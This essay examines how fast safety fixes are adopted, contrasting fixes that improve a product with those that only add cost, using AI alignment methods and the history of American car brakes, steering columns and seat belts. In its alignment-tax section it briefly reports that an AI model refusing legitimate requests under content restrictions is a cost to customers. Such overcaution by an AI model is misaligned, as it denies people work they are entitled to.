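# Safety fixes that improve the product and safety fixes that only cost: how fast each is adopted

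## Fixes that pay for themselves and fixes that only cost

A safety fix is a change to a product that makes it less likely to harm someone. Some fixes also make the product sell better or cost less to run, while others add expense without any benefit the customer would notice. AI companies face choices of both kinds. In March 2022 OpenAI published its paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards answers that people rate higher. By January 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant had all been trained with RLHF. Researchers had developed the method to make models do what people want, and it also gave customers a better product. Its quick adoption therefore doesn't show whether AI companies would adopt a fix that earns them nothing.

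A *bundled fix* is a safety improvement that also gives the adopter a selling point or a saving, such as better handling, lower running costs or a more useful model. A *pure-cost fix* adds cost or inconvenience and gives the adopter no benefit that anyone notices in ordinary use. Most real fixes lie somewhere between the two.

### The adoption rule

A firm adopts a fix unprompted, meaning without an order to adopt that particular fix, when

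g + p > c

Here g is the private gain, meaning what the firm earns or saves through the fix, and p covers the penalties, liability payments and lost reputation it expects to avoid. The cost c includes parts, labour and any sales the firm loses because the fix makes the product worse. A fix is fully bundled when g alone exceeds c. With a pure-cost fix, g is zero, so the firm's decision depends on whether p exceeds c.

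In an invented example, a company sells 100,000 electric heaters a year, and an engineer proposes a switch that cuts the power when a heater falls over. The switch costs $4 a heater, so c is $400,000. It would prevent ten fires that each year's heaters would otherwise eventually start, which would do $600,000 of damage to the owners and $400,000 to their neighbours. Few shoppers look for such a switch, so the company expects it to bring only 2,000 extra sales, at a profit of $20 each, which makes g $40,000. Victims seldom sue, so the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, which makes p $100,000. Because g and p together come to $140,000, less than c, the company turns the switch down.

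| What changes | g | p | c | g + p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $140,000 | Reject |
| A consumer magazine recommends only heaters with the switch, and extra sales rise to 16,000 | $320,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $420,000 | Adopt |
| Courts make the company pay for 40% of the damage | $40,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $440,000 | Adopt |
| The price of the switch falls to $1.20 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $140,000 | Adopt |

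The switch is identical in all four rows. After the magazine's recommendation, it is close to a bundled fix because shoppers now pay for it. After the court rulings, the company also installs it, but it still adds almost no sales, and the company would have reason to drop it if the courts became more lenient. A fix's place on the scale therefore depends on the market as well as the engineering.

The company's first decision was bad for everybody else, since the switch would have prevented $1 million of damage for $400,000. Part of the problem is that buyers cannot see the risk. The owners' share of the damage is $6 a heater, so a buyer who knew the odds would pay $4 for the switch, and the company could charge for it. Better information would solve that problem, but it would not be enough if the switch cost $8. The total cost would then be $800,000, still less than the damage, but even a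 well-informed buyer would pay only $6, because the rest of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Something else, such as a court or a regulator, would have to make the company count the neighbours' losses.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield apply the same reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accept that market forces push companies to make products safe, and that a company has more reason to be careful if it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time. But they add that markets alone may lead companies to invest too little in safety, and that safety failures can hurt people who never used the product. Liability law and safety regulation are meant to correct this by informing consumers, pushing companies to invest more and compensating the injured. In the rule, better information raises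 g and compensation raises p. Legal scholars debate whether it is efficient to use liability and regulation together.

### Who benefits

A fix can benefit the seller, the buyer or third parties, who neither bought nor sold the product. A seat belt usually protects the buyer or someone in the buyer's family. The external benefit of a fix is the harm it prevents to third parties, like the neighbours in the heater example.

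Insurance claims roughly show the split in real products. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a nonprofit that collects American insurance data, compared Volvos that had City Safety, a crash-avoidance system, with other midsize luxury SUVs. According to HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012), claims for damage to the driver's own car were 22% less frequent with the system, and claims for damage to other people's property were 27% less frequent. So City Safety did at least as much for strangers as for the Volvo's owner. The owner would pay for less damage to their own car and perhaps for a lower premium, and Volvo's g depends on how much of either a buyer notices in the showroom.

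Third parties sometimes get protection quickly when it comes with another feature. Carmakers introduced automatic emergency braking in the 2006 model year and a version that also detects pedestrians in 2011. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) found the basic system standard on 78% of vehicle series in the 2023 model year and the pedestrian version on 77%. By then, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and an insurers' institute had brokered a voluntary commitment by carmakers to fit automatic braking to new vehicles. Once the brakes and sensors are in the car, recognising a pedestrian probably adds little to the cost.

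The rule assumes that a firm weighs its total costs and savings, but the person who makes the choice may care about other things. *Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013) compares two advances in nineteenth-century surgery. A dentist first demonstrated ether anaesthesia in public in Boston in October 1846. Surgeons in Paris and London were using it by mid-December, and within seven years virtually every hospital in America and Britain had adopted it. Joseph Lister published his antiseptic method in 1867, after it had strikingly reduced deaths from infection, but it took a generation to become routine.

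Gawande rejects the economic explanation for why anaesthesia spread faster than antisepsis. He argues that both would have attracted paying patients, and that patients who survived were more likely to pay. He points instead to two differences. Pain was visible and immediate, while germs were invisible and did their damage later. Both methods helped patients, but only anaesthesia made the surgeon's work easier, whereas Lister's carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands.

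This is a difficulty for g + p > c. The rule fits both cases if we count the surgeon's comfort in g and his burned hands in c. But then almost any outcome will fit, because someone can always find an unrecorded cost after the event. The rule can be tested only if the estimates of g, p and c come from evidence other than the speed of adoption, such as sales figures, prices, court awards, or what managers wrote at the time.

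### Measuring adoption speed

*Adoption speed* here means how long a working fix takes, once available, to appear in nearly all new products. Its spread to nearly all products in use is measured separately and can take decades longer.

The measured speed of adoption depends on the start date chosen. Antilock brakes first appeared on the 1971 Chrysler Imperial, but carmakers have sold the modern kind continuously only since the 1985 model year. HLDI expected them to be available on 95% of registered American vehicles in 2015, 44 years after the Chrysler and 30 years after continuous sale began. Similarly, the other leading developers adopted RLHF less than a year after the InstructGPT paper, but about five years after researchers published early work on training systems from human preferences in 2017.

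Electronic stability control shows how much the other measures can differ. The system brakes individual wheels to keep a skidding car on the driver's intended path. NHTSA linked it to a 5% lower chance of a passenger car being in any police-reported crash. Carmakers introduced it in the 1995 model year, and HLDI forecast in 2012 that it would be standard or optional on 95% of registered vehicles in 2029. The trade press at the time repeated this as stability control needing 34 years to reach 95% of vehicles, as in Automotive Fleet's *Study Says Automotive Safety Technologies Take Average of 30 Years* (2012).

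Most of those 34 years have little to do with carmakers' reluctance. By the 2010 model year stability control was standard on 91% of new vehicle series and optional on another 4%, yet it was available on only 27% of registered vehicles. The share of series somewhat overstates the share of new cars sold with a new feature, because luxury models get it first and sell in small numbers. NHTSA then made stability control compulsory on light vehicles built from September 2011. The remaining 18 years of the forecast are the time needed for old cars to leave the road. HLDI similarly estimated that forward collision warning, which alerts a driver who is closing too fast on the car ahead, would not have reached 95% of vehicles until 2034 even if every new car had carried it from the 2013 model year.

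HLDI's 2024 update estimated that 80% of registered vehicles had stability control in 2023 and pushed the date for reaching 95% back to 2034, a wait of 39 years. Cars in the United States are lasting longer, and their average age is now 12.8 years, up about 10% in a decade, according to the National Safety Council.

Vehicle turnover takes up so much of the total time that the share of vehicles in use with a fix hides differences between fixes. In the 2012 forecasts, antilock brakes, front airbags, side airbags and stability control each took 30 to 34 years from the start of continuous sale to reach 95% of vehicles, although federal law required only front airbags and stability control. The share of new models with each fix shows the differences better. Side airbags and stability control both arrived in the 1995 model year. Five years later, side airbags were standard on 24% of vehicle series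 and stability control on 10%. By 2010 the shares were 92% and 91%. This comparison also needs care near a legal deadline, because carmakers know the date in advance and start fitting the equipment early.

It is also hard to count how many cars have a feature, because it may be available on a model without being on the car that the customer bought. By HLDI's estimate, buyers could have had lane departure warning on 41% of the vehicles registered in 2023, but only 28% actually carried it. For adaptive cruise control with lane centring, the figures were 12% and 5%. Registration data also don't show whether drivers use the devices they have, and some may switch off the lane warning or not wear a seat belt.

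Most AI products have no equivalent of old cars still on the road. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for all its users in a day, so a fix reaches products in use almost as soon as it reaches new ones. Models that people have downloaded are the exception, because those copies stay as they are. The months that RLHF took should therefore be compared with the roughly 15 years that stability control took to reach nearly all new cars, since comparing them with the 34-year figure exaggerates the contrast.

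### The alignment tax

AI researchers call much of what the rule counts as cost the *alignment tax*. It is the extra expense, delay or lost performance that comes from aligning an AI system, which means making it pursue what people want it to pursue. In the entry on the term at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, markovial and Dakara stress that the tax includes developer time and computing power as well as money. They describe one extreme with no tax, where a developer loses nothing by aligning the system and might as well do it, and another with the maximum tax, where aligning the system makes it useless and the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

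Wiktionary traces the phrase "alignment tax" to a talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at a San Francisco conference in August 2019. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that an aligned system takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing and cannot always do things the fastest way. Christiano said that companies and governments can be willing to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it until developers pay it without much persuasion. In the terms of the adoption rule, reducing the tax lowers c, while willingness to pay it requires a large p or unusual conscientiousness.

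Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, which he guessed, very roughly, at 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost in the case of InstructGPT. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. OpenAI's alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time of his post the company could produce a fairly good model within three. A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task, and Leike proposed measuring it in computing power. If the aligned model needs T% more computation when in use to match the unaligned one, the tax is T%. A developer who must always generate two answers and keep the better one pays 100%. One who must generate four answers on a tenth of tasks pays 30%, since one of the four would have been necessary anyway.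 (Leike's post gives 40%.)

He thought the performance tax mattered most in a competitive market. Business customers can switch models easily, so a company might lose many of them over even a 10% tax. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. He noted that this was only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

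The tax, which is c minus g in the rule, is negative when the safe version is also the better product. The firm then adopts the fix even if p is zero, and some researchers argue for seeking out methods of this kind. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested models with and without 14 sample conversations, placed before the input, that showed a polite and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the conversations made the small models do worse, but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better. On a language test called Lambada, there was a small tax at every size. The team warned that stronger interventions might carry a larger tax.

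A method can also have a negative tax overall even though part of it has a positive one. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, but added that this preference did not account for content restrictions, which might carry their own tax if the model refused legitimate requests. Human raters can reward both helpful answers and refusals to assist with something dangerous. A developer that trained only for helpfulness would keep most of the commercial gain. Refusals bring in less revenue, and customers mind them most when they block someone who meant no harm.

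## Disc brakes and dual master cylinders in American cars

During the 1960s and 1970s, American carmakers replaced front drum brakes with disc brakes, which drivers could feel and liked, and added dual master cylinders, which most drivers would never notice. The same firms made both changes to the same models over roughly the same years, which allows a nearly direct comparison between a safety fix that improves the product and one that only adds cost. Kahane (1983), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of Two Braking Improvements for Passenger Cars*, measured how fast each change spread, what it cost and how many crashes it prevented. He did the study for NHTSA, which a 1981 presidential order required to review its major rules.

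### How each change works

When a driver presses the brake pedal, a piston in the master cylinder pushes fluid through pipes to the wheels, and the pressure applies the brakes. In a car with a single hydraulic circuit, a leak anywhere lets the pressure escape, and all four wheels can lose their brakes at once. The U.S. Department of Transportation warned owners of some General Motors school buses built from 1959 to 1962 of this danger. The tailpipe ran above a flexible brake line near the rear axle. If it touched and ruptured the line, the driver would lose all service braking, because the bus had only one hydraulic system.

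A dual master cylinder has two chambers, each supplying its own brake circuit. In most rear-wheel-drive cars, one circuit serves the front brakes and the other serves the rear. In front-wheel-drive cars, each circuit usually serves one front wheel and the diagonally opposite rear wheel. If one circuit leaks, the driver can still stop the car with the other, though over a longer distance, and the pressure difference between the chambers turns on a warning light. The second circuit and the warning light don't benefit a driver whose brakes never leak.

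In a drum brake, curved shoes press outwards against the inside of a drum that turns with the wheel. In a disc brake, pads squeeze a flat metal disc from both sides. Overheating weakens the grip of either kind, but a hot drum also expands away from its shoes, while a hot disc expands towards its pads. Discs shed heat and water more easily than drums. They also adjust themselves well as they wear, which keeps the left and right brakes balanced, so the car is less likely to pull to one side.

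The difference drivers noticed most was the feel of the pedal. With discs, braking force rises roughly in proportion to pedal pressure. A turning drum pulls its shoes harder against itself, so braking force rises faster than pedal pressure and the driver can lock the wheels by accident. This effect also gives drums more braking force for a given push, so larger cars with discs usually needed power assistance to keep the pedal from being too heavy. Discs do not in themselves shorten a car's stopping distance.

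Disc brakes were used in racing and on European cars before American makers adopted them. Jaguar won the 24-hour race at Le Mans in 1953 with disc-braked cars, on a circuit where drivers repeatedly had to brake from very high speed, and Citroën put front discs on its DS saloon in 1955. At first, Americans could get disc brakes only on imported cars. Domestic makers began with expensive models such as the Lincoln and the Ford Thunderbird in the 1965 model year. The adoption time for disc brakes in the United States is ten years longer if counted from the Citroën instead of the Lincoln.

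### How fast each one spread

Kahane compiled the share of new domestic cars that had each part. The last column shows power brakes, which make the pedal easier to press, because heavy cars with discs needed them.

| Model year | Front disc brakes | Dual master cylinders | Power brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 1962 | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| 1964 | 0% | 7% | 29% |
| 1965 | 2% | 7% | 32% |
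| 1966 | 3% | unknown | 35% |
| 1967 | 6% | 100% | 41% |
| 1968 | 13% | 100% | 42% |
| 1969 | 28% | 100% | 49% |
| 1970 | 41% | 100% | 51% |
| 1971 | 63% | 100% | 57% |
| 1972 | 74% | 100% | 68% |
| 1973 | 86% | 100% | 76% |
| 1974 | 84% | 100% | 67% |
| 1975 | 93% | 100% | 76% |
| 1976 | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| 1977 | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Disc brakes took twelve years to go from 2% of new cars to all of them, while dual master cylinders took two years to go from 7% to all. Dual master cylinders reached every new car a year before a federal standard began requiring split braking systems in January 1968. Before that rapid rise, their share had not been growing. It was under 10% in 1962 and slightly lower in 1965.

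Purchase price does not explain why discs were adopted more slowly than dual master cylinders. Kahane's best estimate, from a contractor's analysis of production parts, was that front discs added $2.90 to the price of a car in 1982 dollars and a dual master cylinder added $9.50. The disc figure is uncertain because it averages seven models, three of which became cheaper after the change and four more expensive. Kahane was not sure that discs raised production costs at all.

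Disc brakes may have spread slowly because buyers wanted them. A carmaker can charge extra for a feature buyers want, so it has a reason to keep that feature on expensive models or the options list for a while. The order of adoption fits this. After the Lincoln and Thunderbird, full-sized Chevrolets got discs mainly in 1970 and 1971, and the Maverick, a cheap Ford, mostly in 1975 and 1976. But carmakers also had to retool for a new front brake and add power assistance to heavier cars, and either would have slowed adoption even if they had wanted discs on every model at once.

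### Measuring the crashes prevented

Kahane used police reports, in which officers recorded whether defective brakes had contributed to a crash. The reports came from North Carolina's files for 1971 to 1981, Texas files for 1972, 1974 and 1977, and the national census of fatal crashes for 1975 to 1981. Brakes fail mostly on old cars, often because their owners have neglected them, so a simple comparison of 1965 and 1972 models would mix the effect of better equipment with the effect of age. Regression can separate the two by estimating the effects of several factors at once.

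For each model year in each calendar year, Kahane took P, the percentage of crash-involved cars whose defective brakes had contributed to the crash. The best fit to the North Carolina data was

P = 2.629 − 0.007 × DUAL − 0.006 × DISC + 0.01 × AGE² − 0.0002 × WEIGHT

with further small adjustments for the calendar year. DUAL and DISC are the percentages of that model year's cars with each part, AGE is in years and WEIGHT in pounds. Raising DUAL from 0 to 100 therefore lowers P by 0.7 percentage points. On these figures, defective brakes would have contributed to 2.0% of crash involvements if no car had either part, 1.3% if every car had only the dual cylinder, and 0.7% if every car had both.

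Kahane got the same result for dual cylinders, 0.7 points, with data from Texas, and about 0.6 points in both states when he counted only crashes with injuries. In a separate study, investigators at Indiana University examined 420 cars in depth after crashes and found that gross brake failure contributed in 2.6% of cases. Most of those failures were hydraulic leaks in cars with a single master cylinder, and the investigators judged that a dual cylinder would have prevented many of the crashes.

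Discs were harder to assess because they spread gradually. A regression can easily overstate their effect by including improvements that come from cars being newer. Kahane therefore used 20 groups of models that had switched to discs at different times, which gave him 2,066 data points in North Carolina. The estimated effect of discs then fell from 0.6 points to 0.17. To check for false effects, he also added two imaginary brake improvements in arbitrarily chosen model years. Neither had a significant estimated effect, and the estimate for discs barely changed. In Texas, however, the same breakdown by model gave discs an effect of only 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant and vanished once he added the imaginary improvements.

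The fatal-crash data, taken at face value, would reverse the ranking, since the regression gave discs 0.55 points and dual cylinders only 0.34. Kahane set this result aside partly because police in many states seem to under-report brake defects, and partly because there were too few fatal crashes to divide by model. His caution about discs was reasonable, since the crude North Carolina estimate had been similar, at 0.6, before the breakdown by model cut it by more than two-thirds. If the fatal-crash estimate for discs shrank in the same proportion, discs would prevent about 58 deaths a year and dual cylinders, still at 0.34 points, about 128. Dual cylinders would then rank first, as in Kahane's conclusions, but by a narrower gap.

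He calculated his own figures by applying the North Carolina percentages to national totals. About 37,500 people a year died in crashes involving at least one car; 0.7% of that is roughly 260, and 0.17% is 64.

| Once every car has the part | Front disc brakes | Dual master cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented a year (range) | 64 (38–90) | 260 (220–310) |
| Injuries prevented a year | 5,700 | 24,000 |
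| Police-reported crashes prevented a year | 9,800 | 40,000 |
| Property damage prevented a year | $32 million | $132 million |
| Added purchase price per car | $2.90 | $9.50 |
| Added fuel over the car's life | $5.21 | $2.25 |
| Added repairs over the car's life | $12.97 | $5.20 |
| Total cost per car | $21.08 | $16.95 |

With ten million cars sold a year, discs cost about $210 million a year in total and dual cylinders about $170 million. To compare value for money, Kahane counted about 17 non-fatal hospital stays as equal to one death. On that scale, each million dollars spent on dual cylinders prevented the equivalent of 2.4 deaths, compared with 0.5 for discs. Savings on property damage alone nearly covered the cost of the dual cylinders. Repairs were the largest item in the cost of discs, and the estimate for them is based partly on enquiries at garages around Washington, where a front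 disc job cost about $10 more than a drum job.

Disc brakes, the bundled fix, therefore took longer than dual master cylinders to reach every car and saved about a quarter as many lives. The qualities buyers liked in discs also had little to do with the lives they saved. If an even pedal helps a driver judge stopping distances, a car with discs should less often be the striking car in a two-car rear-end collision. In North Carolina's data, discs lowered the likelihood of being the striking car by 0.2 points, far too little to distinguish from chance, and on wet roads and in hilly areas cars with discs were more often the striking car. The data also showed no added benefit from resistance to water and heat. In the first North Carolina regression, discs had the same 0.6-point benefit on wet roads and in the hilly west of the state as everywhere else.

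Kahane suggested that wet or overheated brakes rarely cause crashes, because drivers seldom soak their brakes and many know to use a low gear on long descents. He tentatively credited most of the discs' benefit to better balance between the left and right wheels on badly maintained cars, which a buyer test-driving a new car would not notice.

### Whether the rules drove adoption

Disc brakes spread mainly through the market and dual master cylinders mainly through the law, but both the market and the law played some part in each case, which complicates the comparison.

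No federal rule ever required disc brakes. In November 1970, NHTSA proposed tougher brake tests, with stricter limits on how much braking a car could lose through heat or water. It planned to apply them from October 1972, but revised them several times, and they took effect for cars only in January 1976 (Kahane 2015, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*). Some cars with drums on all four wheels could pass the tests, but discs made passing easier, and Ford put discs first among the changes it had made to comply.

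The 1971 models were already on sale when NHTSA published its proposal, and 63% of them had discs. Unless carmakers knew the proposal was coming, it can account for no more than the last 37 percentage points of the spread. It probably did speed up the end of the switch, since the share rose from 84% to 99% in the two model years before and during the standard's arrival. The spread among light trucks also suggests that demand was the main cause. The standard did not cover them until September 1983, yet by the 1978 model year most new cars and light trucks had front discs.

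The law came too late to be the direct cause of the switch to dual cylinders. According to the Federal Highway Administration, President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, which let the government set safety standards for all new cars. The 1967 models, all with dual cylinders, were about to go on sale, so carmakers must have settled their design well before the signing. The government did not publish its final brake standard until February 1967.

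Federal purchasing rules fit the timing better. The Roberts Act of August 1964, listed in the U.S. Code as *Prohibition on acquisition or purchase of motor vehicles by Federal Government* (2000), barred federal agencies from buying cars without the safety devices required by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency. The GSA's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965) took effect on 28 September 1966, just as the 1967 models were arriving. Bunch and Kubacki's *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (1978) traces the federal brake standard to one of the GSA's purchasing standards, though Kahane traces it largely to practices that the Society of Automotive Engineers had recommended by 1966.

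Federal agencies bought only a small share of American cars, but a carmaker that has to build a split system for them may find it simpler to fit the part to every car. In the adoption rule, those orders add to g, and the prospect of legislation adds to p. Congress had held hearings on car safety since 1956, and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the design of General Motors' Corvair, had made car safety a public issue. The carmakers' planning papers from 1964 to 1966 would show which pressure mattered most. Some pressure was evidently necessary, because for four years, when adoption was left to the market, fewer than a tenth of cars had the part.

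Bunch and Kubacki report that carmakers then believed that the public would not pay for safer designs and that safety hurt sales. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board saw enough value in the government's purchasing power to urge the General Services Administration to resume issuing stricter standards for federal cars, ahead of the standards for all cars.

The first standards were also unusually easy to meet. Congress had left little time to write them, so officials drew on the purchasing standards and on a list of proposals from the carmakers. Bunch and Kubacki found that the industry supported all but one of the resulting standards, and that most cars already had the equipment. Their ratings of industry opinion came a decade later, from a consultant who had spent years monitoring safety standards for the carmakers' trade association. But in *Safety in Motoring* (1967), The Press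 reported that a set of proposed standards had "raised a storm of protest from manufacturers", though they were building most of the changes into their 1968 cars. Many of their objections, including Ford's submission in January 1967, concerned the time allowed. Despite these objections, regulators had mostly chosen equipment that the industry could fit at once, so the quick adoption of the dual cylinder is weak evidence of how fast a law can spread a fix that still needs years of engineering.

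### The steering column as a second check

The energy-absorbing steering column reached American cars at almost the same time but did not benefit the driver in ordinary use. Older columns were rigid poles fixed to the front of the car and could move back towards the driver in a frontal crash. They were by far the most common source of fatal or serious injury to drivers in such crashes. The new column was made of tubes that slid into one another. One sliding section, in the engine compartment, kept damage to the front of the car from pushing the steering wheel backwards. Another, in front of the driver, shortened under the driver's weight, while a part such as a crushable metal mesh resisted the movement with a force meant to be survivable.

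According to Kahane's 2015 review, carmakers introduced these columns over the 1967 and 1968 model years, and the federal standard required them on cars built from January 1968. Bunch and Kubacki write that complying cars began to appear in the 1969 model year, but also that all General Motors cars and some Chryslers met the specification before the standard existed. As with the brakes, a purchasing rule came first. The General Services Administration's *Impact absorbing steering wheel and column displacement for automotive vehicles* (1965) set similar requirements for federal cars, and officials based the general standard on a later version of it.

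General Motors had led more than eight years of research on the column before the government acted, so regulation does not explain the invention. The company also licensed its design to other firms, which gave it a private gain that other firms fitting the column did not have. The industry called the standard excellent. In 1970, officials proposed raising the test's impact speed from 15 to 20 miles an hour and reducing the force allowed on the driver's chest. Every manufacturer that responded objected, and the government dropped the plan.

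The best evidence that the rule mattered comes from light trucks, which the column standard did not cover until September 1981. Carmakers put the columns into trucks gradually, from about 1970 to 1982, even though they already had a working design and were fitting it to every car. Part of the delay was an engineering problem, because the steering columns in large vans stood almost upright and could not easily collapse in the direction the driver would move in a crash. The evidence is weaker for dual cylinders. Kahane thinks trucks probably got them at about the same time as cars, although the brake standard did not apply to trucks until 1983. If so, carmakers were willing to put them in trucks without being required to, once they were making them for cars.

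Head restraints, which limit whiplash when another car hits from behind, followed the legal deadline even more closely. The standard took effect in January 1969, and the share of cars with head restraints rose from 12% of 1968 models to 88% of 1969 models. The standard did not cover light trucks, and most domestic pickups got head restraints only between the 1989 and 1992 model years, after the government proposed extending the rule to them in 1988. But most vans and sport utility vehicles had head restraints or high seat backs by 1983 without any requirement.

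## Seat belts, from optional extra to legal duty

A seat belt works only when someone fastens it, whereas a dual master cylinder protects drivers without any action on their part. The spread of seat belts therefore depended first on carmakers, who had to decide whether to fit them at a cost of a few dollars each, and then on drivers and passengers, who had to decide whether to put up with a small nuisance on every trip. Nearly all new American cars had front belts by 1965, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in nine wore one.

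### The evidence for belts and the case against them

Nash, one of the smaller American carmakers, put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949, decades after pilots began using them. A year later the company found only about 1,000 in use. George Romney, who later ran Nash's successor, American Motors, told Congress that customers had wanted the belts taken out. In *Seat Belts* (1979), a history written for NHTSA, Ronan notes that nobody had yet made a serious effort to explain belts to the public. Many people believed they were safer being thrown clear in a crash, or that a belt would trap them in a fire or under water.

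Researchers at Cornell University tested the belief that it was safer to be thrown out of a crashing car by having police and doctors record the damage to cars and injuries to people in every crash in selected areas. They reported in December 1954 that being thrown out more than doubled a person's risk of significant injury. Fires occurred in only 0.2% of crashes with injuries, and submersions in 0.3%. In June 1954 the American Medical Association urged carmakers to consider belts for all cars, and the American College of Surgeons made a similar appeal in February 1955.

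In 1955, Ford compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 that did not, matched by make, weight, seating position, speed and type of impact, and found about 60% less injury of any degree with belts. That estimate was far too high. According to Kahane, a much larger NHTSA analysis in 1984 found that lap belts reduced all injuries by 8% and severe ones by 33%.

General Motors, which sold about half of all new American cars, disagreed. Its executives held that safety meant preventing crashes, a job for driving teachers, police and road builders. They also worried that talk of crashes would spoil the pleasure of driving and hurt sales. Howard Gandelot, the company's safety engineer, said of belts, "We're just waiting to find out if they are any good." General Motors refused to help fund Cornell's research, while Ford and Chrysler gave $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half the project's budget.

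In 1955 Gandelot chaired a committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association that drafted a report against belts. The committee's engineers judged belts unnecessary for safe driving and thought it unethical to recommend them before anyone knew whether they helped or hurt in major collisions. The report mentioned tests at Ohio State University in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window-washers' belts, dropped the cage, and found injuries to the heart and other organs. Engineers from Ford and Chrysler signed the report, but their companies refused to accept its findings, and the association never published it.

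The dog tests were poor evidence about people in cars, but the worry behind them was partly right. In frontal crashes, rear passengers wearing only lap belts were later found to suffer life-threatening abdominal injuries at three times the rate of unbelted passengers, which cancelled out the belts' benefit in those crashes. Kahane reports that lap belts still reduced deaths among rear passengers by 32% overall, because they worked well in rollovers and side impacts.

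### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford introduced its 1956 models in late September 1955 and advertised their safety more heavily than any carmaker had before. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, had read Cornell's work and told doubtful colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did nothing.

Every 1956 Ford came with stronger door latches, a mirror whose plastic backing held broken glass together, and a steering wheel with its hub six inches below the rim, so that it would collapse slowly under the driver. Seat belts were optional, as was padding for the instrument panel and sun visors. The two together cost $25 and the padding alone cost $16, which implies $9 for the belts, although Ronan elsewhere puts a pair of front belts at about $30 installed. Ford supplied both options at cost, so it could profit from them only by selling more cars.

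Ford had a financial reason not to make seat belts standard. At about $5 a belt, putting five belts in each of the 1.5 million cars it hoped to sell would have cost more than $37.5 million, and nobody knew whether customers would use them. Instead, Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of that for safety. It sent dealers brochures picturing crashed Fords beside crashed Chevrolets, and on live television a crane lifted a car by its seat belt.

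Demand surprised Ford. McNamara told Congress that buckle makers who had been supplying about 50 a month suddenly had to meet orders for 1,000 a day, and that Ford could not keep its dealers stocked. Ford later compared the first-year orders for several options.

| Option | First year | Share of Ford buyers ordering it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
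| Seat belts | 1956 | 14% (one in seven) |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

Another count in Ronan gives 11.2% for belts. Ronan does not explain the difference, which may come from counting orders rather than deliveries in a year of shortages. Either figure puts belts ahead of tinted glass and power steering. The comparison somewhat favors the safety options, because power steering and automatic transmission cost much more than a belt or a pad.

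Chevrolet sold its 1956 cars on speed and style, with the slogan "the hot one's even hotter". Chevrolet took an early lead, and General Motors pulled further ahead from late December. In late January 1956 Ford's top management told the public relations department to play safety down. Ford ran new advertisements about performance and styling in March, and by late summer its advertising no longer mentioned safety.

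### Two readings of "safety doesn't sell"

Industry spokesmen concluded from Ford's season and Nash's experience that safety doesn't sell. Market shares don't support the stronger claim that safety advertising drove customers away.

| Share of new car registrations | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 50.7% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Ford | 30.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Chrysler | 12.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

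Ford's share rose slightly in 1956 because its factory sales of cars fell by 25.5% while the industry's fell by 26.6%. Ford had expected heavy losses before it chose what to advertise, since General Motors had restyled the Chevrolet that year and Ford had hardly changed its own cars. One common explanation of the campaign is that McNamara had little else new to sell.

Ford's market share doesn't show that promoting safety helped, either. Ford had about 27% of registrations in the months up to February, when it was promoting safety, and 28.4% over the whole year, so it did a little better after it went back to promoting speed and style. The change is small and could be seasonal. Some Ford officials said the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected, but Ronan doesn't explain how they arrived at that number, and the officials were defending their own division's work.

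A weaker version of the industry's claim, that most customers would not pay for a belt, is easier to defend. Six out of seven Ford buyers did without belts, even after a large advertising campaign. Across the industry, probably only 5 to 7% of people who bought 1956 cars ordered them. In surveys, 31% of would-be Ford buyers at the Chicago car show gave safety as their main reason, but only 14% of actual buyers did.

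Ronan thinks that safety sold well for a new feature and that Ford gave up too early. He is right that a small first-year share doesn't rule out success, since disc brakes also started small and then spread to every car, mainly through the market. But drivers liked the feel of disc brakes, while a belt gave them another thing to do on every trip. Ford might have sold belts to a growing minority for years and still had no commercial reason to put them in every car.

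Ford may also have gained from the campaign while its rivals lost. If pictures of crashes made people less keen on driving, General Motors, with half the market, would have borne about half the lost sales. Ford would have borne little more than a quarter and kept the customers who cared about safety. That would give General Motors a reason to oppose the campaign even if it was helping Ford. Ralph Nader wrote that General Motors executives complained to senior people at Ford, several of whom had once worked for General Motors. Ronan repeats the story from Nader and other critics, but confirming it would require company records.

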